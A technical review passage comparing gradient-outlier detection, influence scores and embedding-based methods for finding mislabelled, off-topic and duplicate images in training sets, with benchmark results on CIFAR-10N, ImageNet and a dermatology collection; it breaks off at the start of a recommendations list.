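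The last layer's gradients are easy to interpret. The layer has one row of weights per class, and the gradient for class c's row is (p_c − y_c) · x. Here x is the image's embedding, p_c is the probability the model assigns to class c, and y_c is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. If the model assigns 95% probability to "wolf" and 5% to "husky" for a photograph labelled "husky", the gradient is 0.95x for the wolf row, −0.95x for the husky row, and zero for all other rows. In ResNet-34, the network in the main experiments, each row has 512 numbers, so the gradient has 5,120 numbers with ten classes and 51,200 with a hundred. Only the hundred-class gradients needed the projection.

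It follows that the L1 norm of the gradient is

2 · (1 − p_label) · (L1 norm of x)

because the labelled class contributes 1 − p_label to the sum and the other classes together contribute the same amount. Ranking images by this norm is almost the same as ranking them by how little the model believes their labels, an older way to look for mislabelled images known as self-confidence. The only difference is the factor for the size of the embedding.

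The two odd rows also matter to an Isolation Forest, which picks the coordinate for each cut at random. With ten classes, the rows for "wolf" and "husky" hold 20% of the coordinates, so 83% of trees would use at least one of those rows within eight cuts. With a hundred classes, the two rows hold 2% of the coordinates, and only 15% of trees would. The projection spreads the two rows over all the new coordinates, so the error affects more cuts, but has a weaker effect on each.

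### Why a detrimental gradient need not be an outlier

An image's influence score is the dot product of its gradient with a fixed vector, H⁻¹v. Detrimental images have negative scores, so their gradients all lie on one side of a flat boundary through the origin. These gradients can be close to the origin or far from it, whereas outliers are gradients far from the bulk in any direction. An example with four gradients, which is not from the paper, shows the difference. Suppose each gradient has two entries, most gradients lie within a distance of 1 from the origin, and H⁻¹v = (2, 1), so a gradient (a, b) has an influence score of 2a + b.

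| Image | Gradient | Distance from origin | Influence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary husky, correct label | (0.3, 0.1) | 0.32 | 0.7 |
| Wolf with the label "husky" | (−4, −3) | 5 | −11 |
| White peacock, correct label | (4, 3) | 5 | 11 |
| Blurred husky that misleads the model slightly | (−0.3, 0.1) | 0.32 | −0.5 |

A detector that removes two of the four images will remove the wolf and the peacock, because both are far from most of the data. By the influence estimate, losing the peacock does as much harm as losing the wolf does good. The blurred husky is also detrimental, but the detector keeps it because it lies in the middle of the data, where Zheng and colleagues showed that Isolation Forest is weakest. One such image does little harm, but a thousand of them would have a combined score of −500, about the same as 45 wolves.

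A better detector wouldn't solve this problem, because the gradients alone don't determine which direction is harmful. That depends on v, the gradient of the validation loss. Without v, the method works only if most of the large gradients lie on the harmful side. This is plausible in a collection with many wrong labels, where most of the images the model gets badly wrong are mislabelled. In a clean collection, the images with the largest gradients are more likely to be rare or difficult ones like the peacock. Chhabra and colleagues acknowledge that their method may be less useful on very high-quality data, but their reason is that such data may contain no outlying gradients.

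The observation that detrimental images are a minority also doesn't follow from convergence. At an exact minimum of the training loss, the training images' gradients add up to zero. Each influence score is the dot product of an image's gradient with the same fixed vector, so the scores add up to zero too, whatever the validation set. In a set of 100 images, 90 could score +1 and 10 could score −9. This fits the observation, and the detrimental images would tend to stand out. But the scores would also add up to zero if 10 images scored +9 and 90 scored −1, and then the outliers would be the most valuable images.

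A related problem arises if the training set is used as the validation set. Its total gradient, v, is then zero at the minimum, so every influence score is zero too. To a first approximation, removing any single image leaves the total training loss unchanged, and no image counts as detrimental. The paper mentions neither this point nor the previous one, but this one affects its experiments. Chhabra and colleagues computed the rival influence scores from training images alone, to make the comparison fair to a method that uses no validation data.

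In practice these scores aren't exactly zero, partly because of weight decay, a rule that keeps shrinking the parameters during training. With weight decay, training settles where the average gradient of the training images is a small multiple of the parameters, with the sign reversed. Putting this average in place of v, and leaving out the Hessian as TracIn does, gives an image's last-layer score as

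(decay rate) × (raw output for the label − average raw output)

where the average weights each class by its probability. For the wolf, the raw output for "husky" is far below the average, which the output for "wolf" dominates, so the score is negative. A TracIn-style score from training images alone would thus turn into another measure of how little the model believes the label, without any information about what helps on new images.

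### Two half moons

Chhabra and colleagues first tried the method on artificial data, where they could plot every gradient. The training set had 250 points in two interlocking crescents, one for each class, and 20 points had the wrong label. A small neural network trained on all 250 points classified 90 of 100 test points correctly.

| Method | Detection accuracy | Test accuracy after removal |
|---|---|---|
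| No removal | – | 90% |
| Outlier gradients, Isolation Forest | 96% | 96% |
| Outlier gradients, L1 or L2 norm | 98% | 87% |
| Influence with the exact Hessian | 90% | 90% |
| TracIn (last checkpoint), LiSSA, DataInf | 82% | 91% |
| Self-influence with LiSSA | 82% | 90% |
| Self-influence with DataInf | 90% | 87% |
| Three label-checking methods, including self-confidence | 82% | 89% |

LiSSA is the iterative procedure Koh and Liang used to avoid writing out the Hessian. DataInf, a later method, replaces the inverse Hessian with a simple formula that takes little compute.

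Detection accuracy is the share of the 250 points that a method correctly classifies as mislabelled or not. Since 230 points have the right label, a method that flags nothing scores 92%, with twenty errors. The Isolation Forest scored 96%, with ten errors, and all nine competing methods scored below 92%.

The 82% figure is suspicious because a method gets exactly this score if it flags 25 points that all have correct labels. If so, self-confidence missed every mislabelled point while the gradient norms found nearly all of them, even though the two rankings should be similar because the gradient in a two-class model contains the factor p − y. The comparison on this dataset is therefore weak evidence that outlier gradients are better than the alternatives.

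The two norms detected the mislabelled points best, yet removing the points they flagged lowered the model's accuracy by three percentage points. Their 98% score would be consistent with flagging 25 points, including all 20 mislabelled ones. The other five would be correctly labelled points with large gradients, which in this dataset probably lie near the border between the crescents, where a model needs examples most. Chance may also explain part of the loss, since the standard error of an accuracy near 90% on 100 test points is about three percentage points. The same uncertainty applies to the Isolation Forest's gain of six percentage points.

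### Photographs with human label errors

The main experiments use CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N, which pair the photographs from CIFAR-10 and its 100-class counterpart, CIFAR-100, with labels from paid online workers. Three workers labelled each image in CIFAR-10N, which comes in three versions. "Aggregate" uses the majority vote and has 9% wrong labels, "Random" uses the first worker's label and has 17%, and "Worst" uses a wrong label if any worker gave one and has 40%. CIFAR-100N also has 40% wrong labels. In each case, Chhabra and colleagues trained a ResNet-34, removed 5% of the 50,000 training images, retrained, and measured accuracy on 10,000 test images with clean labels. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over five runs, in percent.

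| Method | Aggregate | Random | Worst | CIFAR-100N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 90.87 ± 0.23 | 89.17 ± 0.31 | 82.27 ± 0.37 | 57.36 ± 0.43 |
| Self-confidence | 91.38 ± 0.19 | 90.09 ± 0.17 | 83.65 ± 0.21 | 60.51 ± 0.51 |
| Normalized margin | 91.33 ± 0.11 | 90.06 ± 0.14 | 83.57 ± 0.32 | 60.94 ± 0.59 |
| TracIn (last checkpoint) | 91.47 ± 0.21 | 89.98 ± 0.20 | 83.38 ± 0.58 | 60.73 ± 0.38 |
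| LiSSA | 91.49 ± 0.34 | 90.05 ± 0.31 | 83.38 ± 0.58 | 60.48 ± 0.29 |
| DataInf | 91.46 ± 0.17 | 90.05 ± 0.38 | 83.40 ± 0.56 | 60.70 ± 0.31 |
| Self-influence, LiSSA | 92.07 ± 0.15 | 89.58 ± 0.11 | 83.01 ± 0.34 | 59.48 ± 0.43 |
| Self-influence, DataInf | 91.41 ± 0.17 | 89.81 ± 0.37 | 83.15 ± 0.22 | 60.56 ± 0.28 |
| TRAK | 91.73 | 90.07 | 83.52 | out of memory |
| Outlier gradients, L1 norm | 91.86 ± 0.14 | 90.66 ± 0.33 | 84.20 ± 0.19 | 60.32 ± 0.42 |
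| Outlier gradients, L2 norm | 92.21 ± 0.14 | 90.25 ± 0.22 | 82.99 ± 0.54 | 61.40 ± 0.22 |
| Outlier gradients, Isolation Forest | 91.36 ± 0.09 | 90.20 ± 0.07 | 83.72 ± 0.18 | 60.99 ± 0.27 |

Normalized margin is the probability of the label minus the highest probability among the other classes. TRAK is an influence method that uses random projections to reduce the dimension of the gradients.

Every method in the table improved on the untrimmed model, so removing suspicious images helps, but the choice between methods matters much less. In each column, the best outlier-gradient variant beat the best competing method by only 0.14 to 0.57 percentage points. Isolation Forest beat DataInf by 0.15 points on Random, 0.32 on Worst and 0.29 on CIFAR-100N, but trailed it by 0.10 on Aggregate. The standard deviations are about as large as these differences, so a different variant might have won with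 other random seeds.

A simple norm beat the Isolation Forest in every column. The L2 norm won on Aggregate and CIFAR-100N, and the L1 norm won on Random and Worst. On Worst, the L2 norm did worse than all the competing methods, and on CIFAR-100N the L1 norm did worse than most of them. A curator without clean test labels couldn't have known which one to choose. On Worst, the L1 norm beat self-confidence by 0.55 points, which is large compared with the spread. This lead presumably comes from the size of the embedding, the only factor by which the two rankings differ if both use the same model.

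TracIn and the normalized margin differ by at most 0.21 points. This agrees with the calculation that a TracIn-style score from training images alone mostly measures how far the labelled class falls behind the others.

Varying the number of trees in the Isolation Forest from 25 to 200 moved the accuracy on Worst between 83.42 and 84.38 without any trend. That range is wider than most of the gaps between methods, which suggests that much of the remaining variation is noise. With the smaller ResNet-18, removing samples improved accuracy by similar amounts, from 0.39 points on Aggregate to 3.36 on CIFAR-100N. The team also tried five trimming budgets on each version of CIFAR-10N, and in 13 of the 15 cases at least one outlier-gradient variant was among the two best methods.

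Other methods handle wrong labels by changing the training procedure rather than removing images. Chhabra and colleagues compared their results with published figures for thirteen such methods. The strongest, early-learning regularization, discourages the network from memorizing wrong labels late in training. It reached 92.38 on Aggregate and 91.46 on Random, better than any outlier-gradient variant, but only 83.58 on Worst, with a standard deviation of 1.13.

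### ImageNet and running times

In their experiment with the most classes, Chhabra and colleagues took 50 images from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, flipped the labels of 20 images per class, and trained a ResNet-18 for ten epochs (passes through the data).

| Method | Accuracy | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 49.2% | – |
| TracIn (last checkpoint) | 51.0% | 23.5 |
| DataInf | 51.5% | 182.3 |
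| Outlier gradients, Isolation Forest | 50.3% | 103.5 |
| Outlier gradients, L1 norm | 51.5% | 44.8 |
| Outlier gradients, L2 norm | 51.2% | 44.7 |

The Isolation Forest was the weakest of the five methods in this test and took more than four times as long as TracIn. The L1 norm matched DataInf in a quarter of the time. The paper gives no spreads for this test, so differences of a few tenths of a point are weak evidence that one method is better than another.

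The outlier tests ran faster than DataInf and LiSSA but slower than TracIn. On CIFAR-10N, the Isolation Forest took about 2 seconds, DataInf 4, LiSSA 23 and self-influence with LiSSA 31, while the norms took 0.5 to 0.8 seconds and TracIn 0.3 to 0.4. On CIFAR-100N, the Isolation Forest took 8.5 seconds, TracIn 5.5, DataInf 15 and LiSSA 115. Chhabra and colleagues attribute the speed advantage to the number of operations, which grows with the number of images times the number of parameters for an outlier test, and also with the number of validation images for TracIn and DataInf. But a curator who only wants the effect on the average validation loss can add up the validation gradients once, before scoring any training image. TracIn then needs little more than one multiplication per image and parameter, which is why it was the fastest method in practice.

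For last-layer gradients, all these times are short compared with the time it takes to train the network for 100 epochs and then retrain it. Speed would matter more with gradients from all layers or with billions of images, but none of the image experiments covered either case.

### Bringing back the validation gradient

If TracIn is already faster than an outlier test, a curator with some trustworthy images may as well use them to score the training data. Yang, Yue and colleagues (2024) studied this option in *Revisit, Extend, and Enhance Hessian-Free Influence Functions*. Two of them, Jian Chen and Hongfu Liu, also worked on outlier gradient analysis. The paper's score is the inner product vᵀg_j at the end of training, with v from a validation set, which amounts to TracIn with a single checkpoint.

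One argument for leaving out the Hessian is that in a deep network it often has no usable inverse. Researchers therefore add a constant λ to its diagonal before inverting it. If λ is small, the inverse may still not exist, and if it is large, the result is close to a multiple of the identity matrix, which has the same effect as leaving the Hessian out. Without the Hessian, the inner product of the gradients may get the size of an image's influence wrong but still get the sign right.

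Their own half-moon test, with 200 points and 20 flipped labels, supports this. Influence scores computed with an approximate Hessian mixed the mislabelled points with the good ones, as in the earlier paper, but the inner product separated them clearly. The approximate Hessian was therefore at least part of the problem with influence scores on this kind of data, and the direction of v was still useful.

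Yang and colleagues again removed 5% of the training images and retrained a ResNet-34 five times in their experiments on photographs. They also used Animal-10N, a set of photographs of ten kinds of animals, some of them mislabelled. Self-TracIn, one of the methods they compared, ranks images by the squared length of their gradient at the end of training, which gives the same order as the L2 variant of outlier gradient analysis when both use the same gradients.

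| Method | Aggregate | Random | Worst | CIFAR-100N | Animal-10N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 91.62 | 90.25 | 85.66 | 56.41 | 80.54 |
| Self-TracIn (gradient length) | 92.03 ± 0.09 | 90.43 ± 0.24 | 86.00 ± 0.18 | 61.99 ± 0.29 | 81.82 ± 0.34 |
| Inner product | 92.42 ± 0.17 | 90.82 ± 0.08 | 86.31 ± 0.35 | 60.59 ± 0.20 | 81.19 ± 0.22 |
| Inner product, ensemble of five | 92.26 ± 0.19 | 91.28 ± 0.29 | 86.50 ± 0.35 | 62.25 ± 0.54 | 82.35 ± 0.55 |

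The inner product was better than gradient length on the three versions of CIFAR-10N and worse on the other two datasets. The ensemble, which averages the inner product over five copies of the network with small random changes to their parameters, was better than gradient length on all five datasets, by 0.23 to 0.85 points. Knowing the direction therefore helps only a little, at least when the large gradients come mainly from wrong labels.

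With no training data removed, ResNet-34 reached 82.27% on Worst in the first paper and 85.66% in the second, although both describe the same network, optimizer, learning rate and number of epochs. This 3.4-point gap is larger than the improvement that any method achieved on that dataset in either paper. Half-point gains in one paper therefore can't be compared with gains in the other.

Chhabra and colleagues also tried combining outlier detection with trusted data. They trained a one-class SVM, which draws a boundary around normal data, on gradients from examples assumed to be good. On US census data where the training and test sets came from different states, it reached an accuracy of 0.806, compared with 0.783 for the best influence method. When the sets came from different years, a self-influence method was slightly better (0.778 against 0.777). However, the good examples were the test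 set, so the detector had already seen the data used to evaluate it.

*Medix* (2025) uses gradient statistics to select candidate outliers from unlabelled data, then trains a separate classifier to tell them apart from trusted labelled examples. Its goal is to recognize data from outside the model's domain, not to improve accuracy by removing detrimental images.

### Do mislabelled images keep large gradients?

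Ranking by gradient length came before the link to outlier detection. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (2020), which introduced TracIn, ranked CIFAR-10 images by self-influence and found more than 80% of the mislabelled ones in the first 20% of the list. Two competing methods, last-layer influence functions and representer points, found less than 50% at the same depth.

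That ranking added up scores from several checkpoints, while outlier gradient analysis uses only the gradients at the end of training. By then, a large network can have memorized even the wrong labels in its training data. Once the model gives the label "husky" a probability of 99% for the wolf photograph, the factor p − y shrinks from −0.95 to −0.01, and the gradient is as short as that of a correctly labeled husky photograph. Dang, Nguyen and Inoue (2025), in *Detecting and Rectifying Noisy Labels*, suspect that this happens when about 5% to 10% of the labels are wrong.

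Dang and colleagues tested influence functions, TracIn and two simpler gradient products on text, using the language model BERT as the classifier. The gradient methods found wrong labels less reliably as the list of suspects grew. On a set of short web-search results in eight categories with random label errors, removing the 20% most suspicious examples lowered accuracy from 88.64% to between 73.81% and 86.53%, depending on the gradient method. On film reviews, the same procedure raised accuracy by 0.27 to 1.03 points. They think random errors may even help a network generalize. A simpler explanation for part of the loss is that a list of 20% can include many good examples.

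Including earlier checkpoints, where the network hasn't yet memorized the errors, didn't help in the image experiments of Yang and colleagues. TracIn with several checkpoints averaged 80.07% over the five datasets, compared with 80.90% without any removal and 82.27% for the inner product at the end of training. They suspect that scores from different stages of training cancel each other out. How much a network memorizes depends on its size, the training time and the share of wrong labels, so curators would have to check on their own data whether gradient length still distinguishes the mislabelled images.

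### Follow-ups on language models

Chhabra and colleagues also applied the method to text. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model, on four tasks after flipping 20% of the labels and kept the 70% of examples that each method rated best. The Isolation Forest on gradients gave the best results on three tasks and tied with self-influence on the fourth.

In a follow-up paper, *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, Vitel and Chhabra (2025) tested the choice of the last layer, again on text. They computed TracIn, DataInf and a cosine version of TracIn separately for different layers of four language models, removed the 30% of examples with the worst scores, and retrained. With the usual averaging of scores over layers and validation examples, the last layer was among the worst at separating wrong labels from right ones. On Mistral 7B, the largest of the four models, the best layers gave test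 accuracies 10% to 15% higher than the worst layers.

Much of the weakness came from the averaging, because a few very large scores can outweigh all the others. Vitel and Chhabra replaced the average with a vote, in which each validation example gives the most votes to the training example it rates least helpful, slightly fewer to the next, and so on. This change moved TracIn on the last layer of Mistral 7B from twelfth to first in their ranking. The same might be true of image models, but the experiment didn't test them. It also didn't test outlier gradients, a method that uses no validation examples and so can't use the vote.

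On the smallest of the newer models, Llama-3.2 1B, no influence method did better than removing examples at random. The mislabelled examples were concentrated at both ends of the influence ranking, so many of them ranked among the most helpful data in the set. An anomaly detector could in principle do better here because it flags both ends, but none of these studies tested this.

The follow-up also measured the correlation between the share of wrong labels a method finds and the accuracy after retraining. With ordinary averaging, it was between 0.4 and 0.7. That agrees with the half-moon result, where the variants that found the most mislabelled points produced a worse model.

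Other recent work has mostly tried to make influence scores faster to compute or more stable. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) report that simple first-order approximations match or outperform standard influence functions and are more than 20 times as fast, which is another reason to leave out the Hessian. In *SG-OIF*, Rao, Jiang and Xu (2025) keep an approximate inverse Hessian, update it during training and give scores less weight whenever the approximation looks unreliable. On CIFAR-10 with 20% wrong labels, about 91% of the images they ranked in the top 1% were mislabelled. They compared their method with TracIn and six others, but not with outlier detection on gradients.

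None of these follow-ups reran the Isolation Forest on image gradients, so the evidence for that variant still comes from the original paper. Its image experiments also cover only wrong labels, from human error or random flips. Chhabra and colleagues planted no backdoors or clean-label poisons, and the gradients of such images may look quite different, because an attacker can choose images whose labels the model readily predicts.

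## Which accidental faults does each kind of ranking find?

Most bad images get into a training set by accident. Annotators choose the wrong label, scrapers collect lecture slides along with photographs, cameras fail to focus, and websites post the same picture twice. The image experiments on outlier gradients covered only wrong labels. Two other studies compared several accidental faults, one with influence scores and the other mostly with detectors that work on embeddings.

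### Influence scores on wrong labels and foreign images

Myrtakis, Tsamardinos and Christophides (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging*, fine-tuned pretrained vision networks on small samples of MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothes) and CIFAR-10 after making 10% of the training images faulty. In some runs they changed labels at random. In others they added foreign images, such as one kind of garment among the digits, and gave them all the same randomly chosen label. They also tried altering the brightness of images or adding stripes.

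They then computed TracIn scores from the last layer's weights and used them to make four rankings. Self-influence uses only an image's effect on itself, and the other three combine its effects on a clean validation set. For each ranking, they flagged as many images as were faulty and measured the F1 score, which combines precision with the share of faulty images found. Because the number of flagged images equals the number of faulty ones, F1 equals precision, and a random ranking scores about 0.10. They repeated every experiment with five random seeds.

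Self-influence was the best of the four at finding random wrong labels, and it worked with all the networks. It got worse as the share of wrong labels fell. For example, in a training set of 4,000 images, 100 difficult but correctly labelled ones might rank above all the mislabelled ones. If 400 images are mislabelled, the top 400 contain 300 of them, and F1 is 0.75. If only 40 are mislabelled, the top 40 contain none, and F1 is zero. Self-influence also did much worse when the wrong labels were all in one class.

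None of the four rankings could separate the foreign or corrupted images from the clean ones, although the fine-tuned networks classified the foreign images with 100% accuracy. The rankings can miss images that the networks classify correctly because the last-layer gradient shrinks as the network gives the label a higher probability. The foreign garments look alike, look like nothing else in the data and have the same label, so the network easily learns to give them that label. When it gives the label 99% probability, a garment's gradient is about a fifth as long as that of a digit recognized with 95% probability, if their embeddings are equally large. A corrupted image, such as a striped 7 labeled "7", also has a small gradient if the network still recognizes the digit.

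The result might be different for a single foreign image. *Scaling Up Influence Functions* (2021) attributes the high self-influence of mislabelled images to memorization, because the model can't infer a wrong label from similar examples. The foreign images in this experiment came in groups of several hundred, but a single X-ray labelled "cat" would have no similar examples either, so it could rank high.

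TracIn also adds up the scores from the whole training run, which can hide a gradient that was large only at the start. Myrtakis and colleagues made a class rare in one tabular dataset. Self-influence from the first epoch alone found every example of that class, while the usual sum found almost none. They didn't try this on images.

Marginal influence, the sum of an image's effects on the validation images, was the worst of the four rankings. Myrtakis and colleagues blame cancellation, since an image that helps some validation images and hurts others can get a sum near zero. The ranking may also have been backwards, because they describe a positive effect as helpful but rank the images with the highest values as the most suspect, which would put the most helpful images first. The poor result is therefore only weak evidence against influence scores sorted in the opposite order.

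### How well self-influence finds wrong labels

Other experiments also mostly show that self-influence finds random wrong labels. Panda and colleagues mislabelled 20% of MNIST and compared how many of the errors each method found as they went down its ranking. TracIn did as well as their own method, which on average beat classic influence functions by about 4% and TRAK by about 14%.

The top of a self-influence list also contains images that are merely ambiguous. In ImageNet, *Scaling Up Influence Functions* found both mislabelled images and cluttered scenes that show more than the labelled object there. In MNIST with no added errors, Zhu and Cangelosi found a barely legible 2 that looks more like a 1. A curator who deletes the top of the list without checking the images would lose these ambiguous ones too.

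*The Mirrored Influence Hypothesis* (2024) reports that, on a subset of CIFAR-10, ranking images by influence functions meant checking 75% of the training images to find 80% of the mislabelled ones, whichever end of the list the search started from. The paper's explanation is that a mislabelled image's gradient can point the opposite way from a clean one's and still be shorter. That is what one would expect if the network had memorized the wrong labels. The paper's own method, which compares an image's loss before and after extra training on that image, found more than 80% of the mislabelled images among the first 300 checked.

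A curator with trusted test images can use the direction of the gradient as well as its length. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) scores each training image by its contribution to the model's mistakes on test images. On MNIST, most of the images with deliberately flipped labels had high scores. Images with flipped labels in CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, also tended to have high scores.

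### Off-topic images in a real collection

The faults in these experiments were artificial. In *CleanPatrick*, Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2025) looked for natural faults in Fitzpatrick17k, a collection of 16,577 skin photographs from two online dermatology atlases, covering 114 diagnoses. They collected 496,377 yes-or-no votes from 933 crowd workers on a platform that screens people for medical knowledge, and combined the votes using a statistical model that estimates each worker's reliability.

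By this measure, 613 images (4%) are off-topic, 3,556 (21%) are near-duplicates and 5,346 (32%) have clearly wrong labels. Three dermatologists checked 400 cases of each kind. The majority of them agreed with the crowd on 96% of the off-topic and near-duplicate cases, but on only 67% of the label errors.

The off-topic images include diagrams and laboratory equipment, but also badly blurred photographs and extreme close-ups. The team ran nine detectors on them, including its own earlier method, SelfClean, which groups similar images step by step and treats those that join a larger group last as the most suspicious. The table shows six of the nine.

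| Method | Precision at 100 | Precision at 500 | Precision at 1,000 | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation Forest | 0.39 | 0.226 | 0.181 | 0.773 | 0.159 |
| HBOS | 0.37 | 0.202 | 0.167 | 0.755 | 0.152 |
| ECOD | 0.38 | 0.212 | 0.174 | 0.757 | 0.162 |
| Deep Isolation Forest | 0.34 | 0.210 | 0.165 | 0.732 | 0.127 |
| k-nearest neighbour | 0.25 | 0.150 | 0.099 | 0.636 | 0.085 |
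| SelfClean | 0.52 | 0.210 | 0.131 | 0.669 | 0.145 |

A random order would have an average precision of about 0.037, so all six methods are useful, but none is accurate enough to delete images without a human check. Gröger and colleagues write in their results section that SelfClean's top candidates are the most reliable, but in their conclusion they write that the classical detectors have higher precision when reviewers have little time. In the full results, the better method depends on how many images reviewers check. Among the first 100 images, SelfClean finds 52 off-topic ones and Isolation Forest 39, although the 95% confidence intervals overlap (42 to 62 and 30 to 49). After 500 images, Isolation Forest is slightly ahead, with 113 against 105. After 1,000, it has found 181 and SelfClean 131.

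The k-nearest-neighbour distance did worst here, although it beat Isolation Forest on most of the ADBench image tests. It may have done worst because off-topic images come in groups, such as similar diagrams from the same atlas, so each has close neighbours.

### Blurred images can look too normal

Blurred photographs may be part of the reason the detectors missed so many off-topic images. Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2023) introduced SelfClean in *Intrinsic Self-Supervision for Data Quality Audits*. They added unsuitable images to three collections until those images made up 5% of the data, and ran the competing detectors on embeddings from a network trained on ImageNet. SelfClean normally uses a network trained from scratch on the collection, without labels, but they also tried it with the ImageNet embeddings. The table gives AUROC.

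| Collection | Added images | Isolation Forest, ImageNet embeddings | SelfClean, ImageNet embeddings | SelfClean, own embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 (animals and vehicles) | X-rays | 0.682 | 0.114 | 0.984 |
| | Blurred | 0.016 | 0.677 | 1.000 |
| Skin photographs | X-rays | 0.933 | 0.989 | 1.000 |
| | Blurred | 0.215 | 0.865 | 0.868 |
| X-rays | Leg scans and device failures | 0.812 | 0.771 | 0.956 |
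| | Blurred | 0.940 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

An AUROC of 0.016 means that Isolation Forest ranked nearly every blurred photograph in STL-10 as more normal than nearly every sharp one. This is probably because strong blurring removes the details the network responds to, so blurred images get middling values in most coordinates and resemble one another. Isolation Forest needs many cuts to isolate such images, so it ranks them as normal. Reversing the ranking would raise the AUROC to 0.984 on STL-10 but lower it to 0.060 on the X-rays, where the blurred images did stand out. A curator who doesn't know what the bad images look like therefore can't tell which end of the ranking to check.

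The embeddings mattered more than the detector. SelfClean was worse than random at finding X-rays among the STL-10 photographs when it used ImageNet embeddings, but nearly perfect when it used embeddings from a network trained on the collection. Such a network learns which differences are common in the collection, but requires a separate training run.

These near-perfect scores didn't carry over to natural faults, where SelfClean reached an AUROC of only 0.67 in CleanPatrick. Its automatic mode, which sets its own threshold, also did poorly on these faults. In Fitzpatrick17k, Gröger and colleagues estimated that fewer than 1% of the images were off-topic and fewer than 1% mislabelled. The crowd workers later found that 4% were off-topic and 32% mislabelled.

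### Wrong labels in embeddings

Because an image's embedding is the same whatever its label, methods that look for label errors combine the embeddings with the labels. SelfClean compares the distance from an image to the nearest image with the same label, d_same, with the distance to the nearest image with a different label, d_other:

score = d_other² / (d_same² + d_other²)

A low score is suspicious. If the wolf labelled "husky" is 0.1 away from the nearest wolf and 0.3 away from the nearest husky, its score is 0.01 / (0.09 + 0.01) = 0.10. With the correct label, it would be 0.90.

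*Confident Learning* (2019) introduced a widely used alternative that uses a classifier's predicted probabilities. The classifier makes each prediction without having trained on that image, so it can't have memorized the label. The threshold for each class is the average probability that the classifier gives to that class for images with its label. If the average for "wolf" is 80% and the classifier gives the wolf photograph a 90% probability of being a wolf, the method counts it as a mislabeled wolf. By counting such cases for every pair of classes, it also estimates how often annotators confuse the two.

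Both methods can find random errors among clearly different classes. With 5% of the labels in STL-10 changed at random, SelfClean reached an average precision of 0.776 with ImageNet embeddings and Confident Learning 0.416. On a small set of skin photographs, both got only about 0.11. On the natural label errors in CleanPatrick, they did hardly better than chance:

| Method | AUROC | Average precision |
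|---|---|---|
| SelfClean | 0.58 | 0.39 |
| BHN (also uses some verified images) | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| NoiseRank (models how images depend on one another) | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| Confident Learning | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| Random order | 0.50 | 0.32 |

Even the best of the top-100 lists contained only about 35 errors, roughly as many as a random sample would.

The large number of similar diagnoses is probably one reason. The SelfClean paper includes a test on about 500 images from the same collection, with 10% of the labels changed at random. When the labels distinguished only 3 broad groups of disease, Confident Learning had an AUROC of 0.80 and SelfClean had 0.81. With 104 diagnoses, or about five images each, Confident Learning fell to 0.46 and SelfClean to 0.69.

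Duplicates are probably another reason. If the atlas shows the mislabelled picture twice, once as a thumbnail, both copies are likely to have the same wrong label. In the wolf example, a copy labelled "husky" at a distance of 0.01 would raise the score from 0.10 to 0.99, making the error look like one of the safest labels in the collection.

The reference verdicts are also uncertain, because the dermatologists agreed only moderately on label errors (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.42, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues, 2025) scored the methods again, replacing each yes-or-no verdict with a probability estimated from the votes. SelfClean stayed first on label errors, but BHN dropped from second place to near the bottom. The order of the methods behind SelfClean means little, since they all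 had average precisions between 0.001 and 0.002 under the new scoring. The ranking of the off-topic detectors hardly changed.

CleanPatrick also includes a test on CIFAR-10N, where SelfClean had an AUROC of 0.61. But Gröger and colleagues describe the original CIFAR-10 labels as the noisy ones, while most researchers, including Chhabra and colleagues, treat them as correct and the crowd workers' labels as noisy. If the test ran as described, the methods were searching for errors in labels that were mostly right, so a low score would be unsurprising. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) gives a better-founded warning about CIFAR-10. It found that the errors Confident Learning flagged didn't match those that people recognized.

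None of the methods in CleanPatrick used an influence score, so it remains open whether gradients would do better on these label errors.

### Duplicates

Outlier detectors are unsuited to finding duplicates. In CleanPatrick, 1,997 of the 2,389 groups of near-duplicates are pairs. An Isolation Forest rarely draws both members of a pair into the same subsample, so it scores each much as if it were the only copy. Scoring by nearest-neighbour distance makes both images look more normal, because each has a close neighbour in the other.

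Influence scores have a similar problem. If a collection contains two copies of the white peacock photograph, removing one changes the model very little because the other remains. Self-influence is low for the same reason. A curator who removes images with little influence might delete both copies and lose the collection's only example of a white peacock.

Ranking pairs of images by distance, closest first, is a better way to find duplicates. On CleanPatrick, SelfClean's distances between embeddings had an AUROC of 0.92, and the 1,000 closest pairs were all duplicates. Two methods that compare pixels did no better than chance.

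This comparison favours embeddings somewhat, because the team had used embeddings from a similar network to choose the pairs that the crowd judged. To measure the bias, they had experts check other pairs. The experts found no duplicates among the 300 pairs that the pixel methods ranked as most similar, but found 26 among 150 pairs chosen using another network's embeddings. The benchmark therefore misses some duplicates, but the advantage of embeddings over pixels appears to be real.

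Duplicates do the most damage when one copy is in the training set and the other in the test set, because the model can score well by having memorized the image. When Gröger and colleagues removed the flagged images from Fitzpatrick17k's test data, the F1 score of a nearest-neighbour classifier fell by 4.1 percentage points. Cleaning the training data as well made little difference, with a median change between −0.7 and +0.4 points across five collections and two kinds of classifier.

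### Which input suits which fault

*OpenDataVal*, a benchmark by Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2023), supports the idea that labels and pictures need separate checks. They tested eleven methods on training sets of 1,000 examples, mostly tabular, and either changed the labels or added random noise to the features. The best method for finding wrong labels, Data-OOB, trains many models on random resamples and checks whether the models that didn't see an example predict its label. LAVA, which measures how far the training data lies from a clean validation set, was generally the best at finding noisy features but no better than random at finding wrong labels.

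Influence scores were close to random on both faults. This doesn't contradict the good results of self-influence, because the benchmark estimated influence scores by training 1,000 models on random subsets and comparing their accuracy, not by using gradients.

*LossVal* (Wibiral, Belaid and colleagues, 2024) combines the two kinds of evidence in a weight for each training example, which the model learns during training. The weights depend on both how well the model predicts the labels and how close the features are to a clean validation set. On twelve tabular datasets, this did about as well as the leading methods.

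For images, the evidence suggests the following choices:
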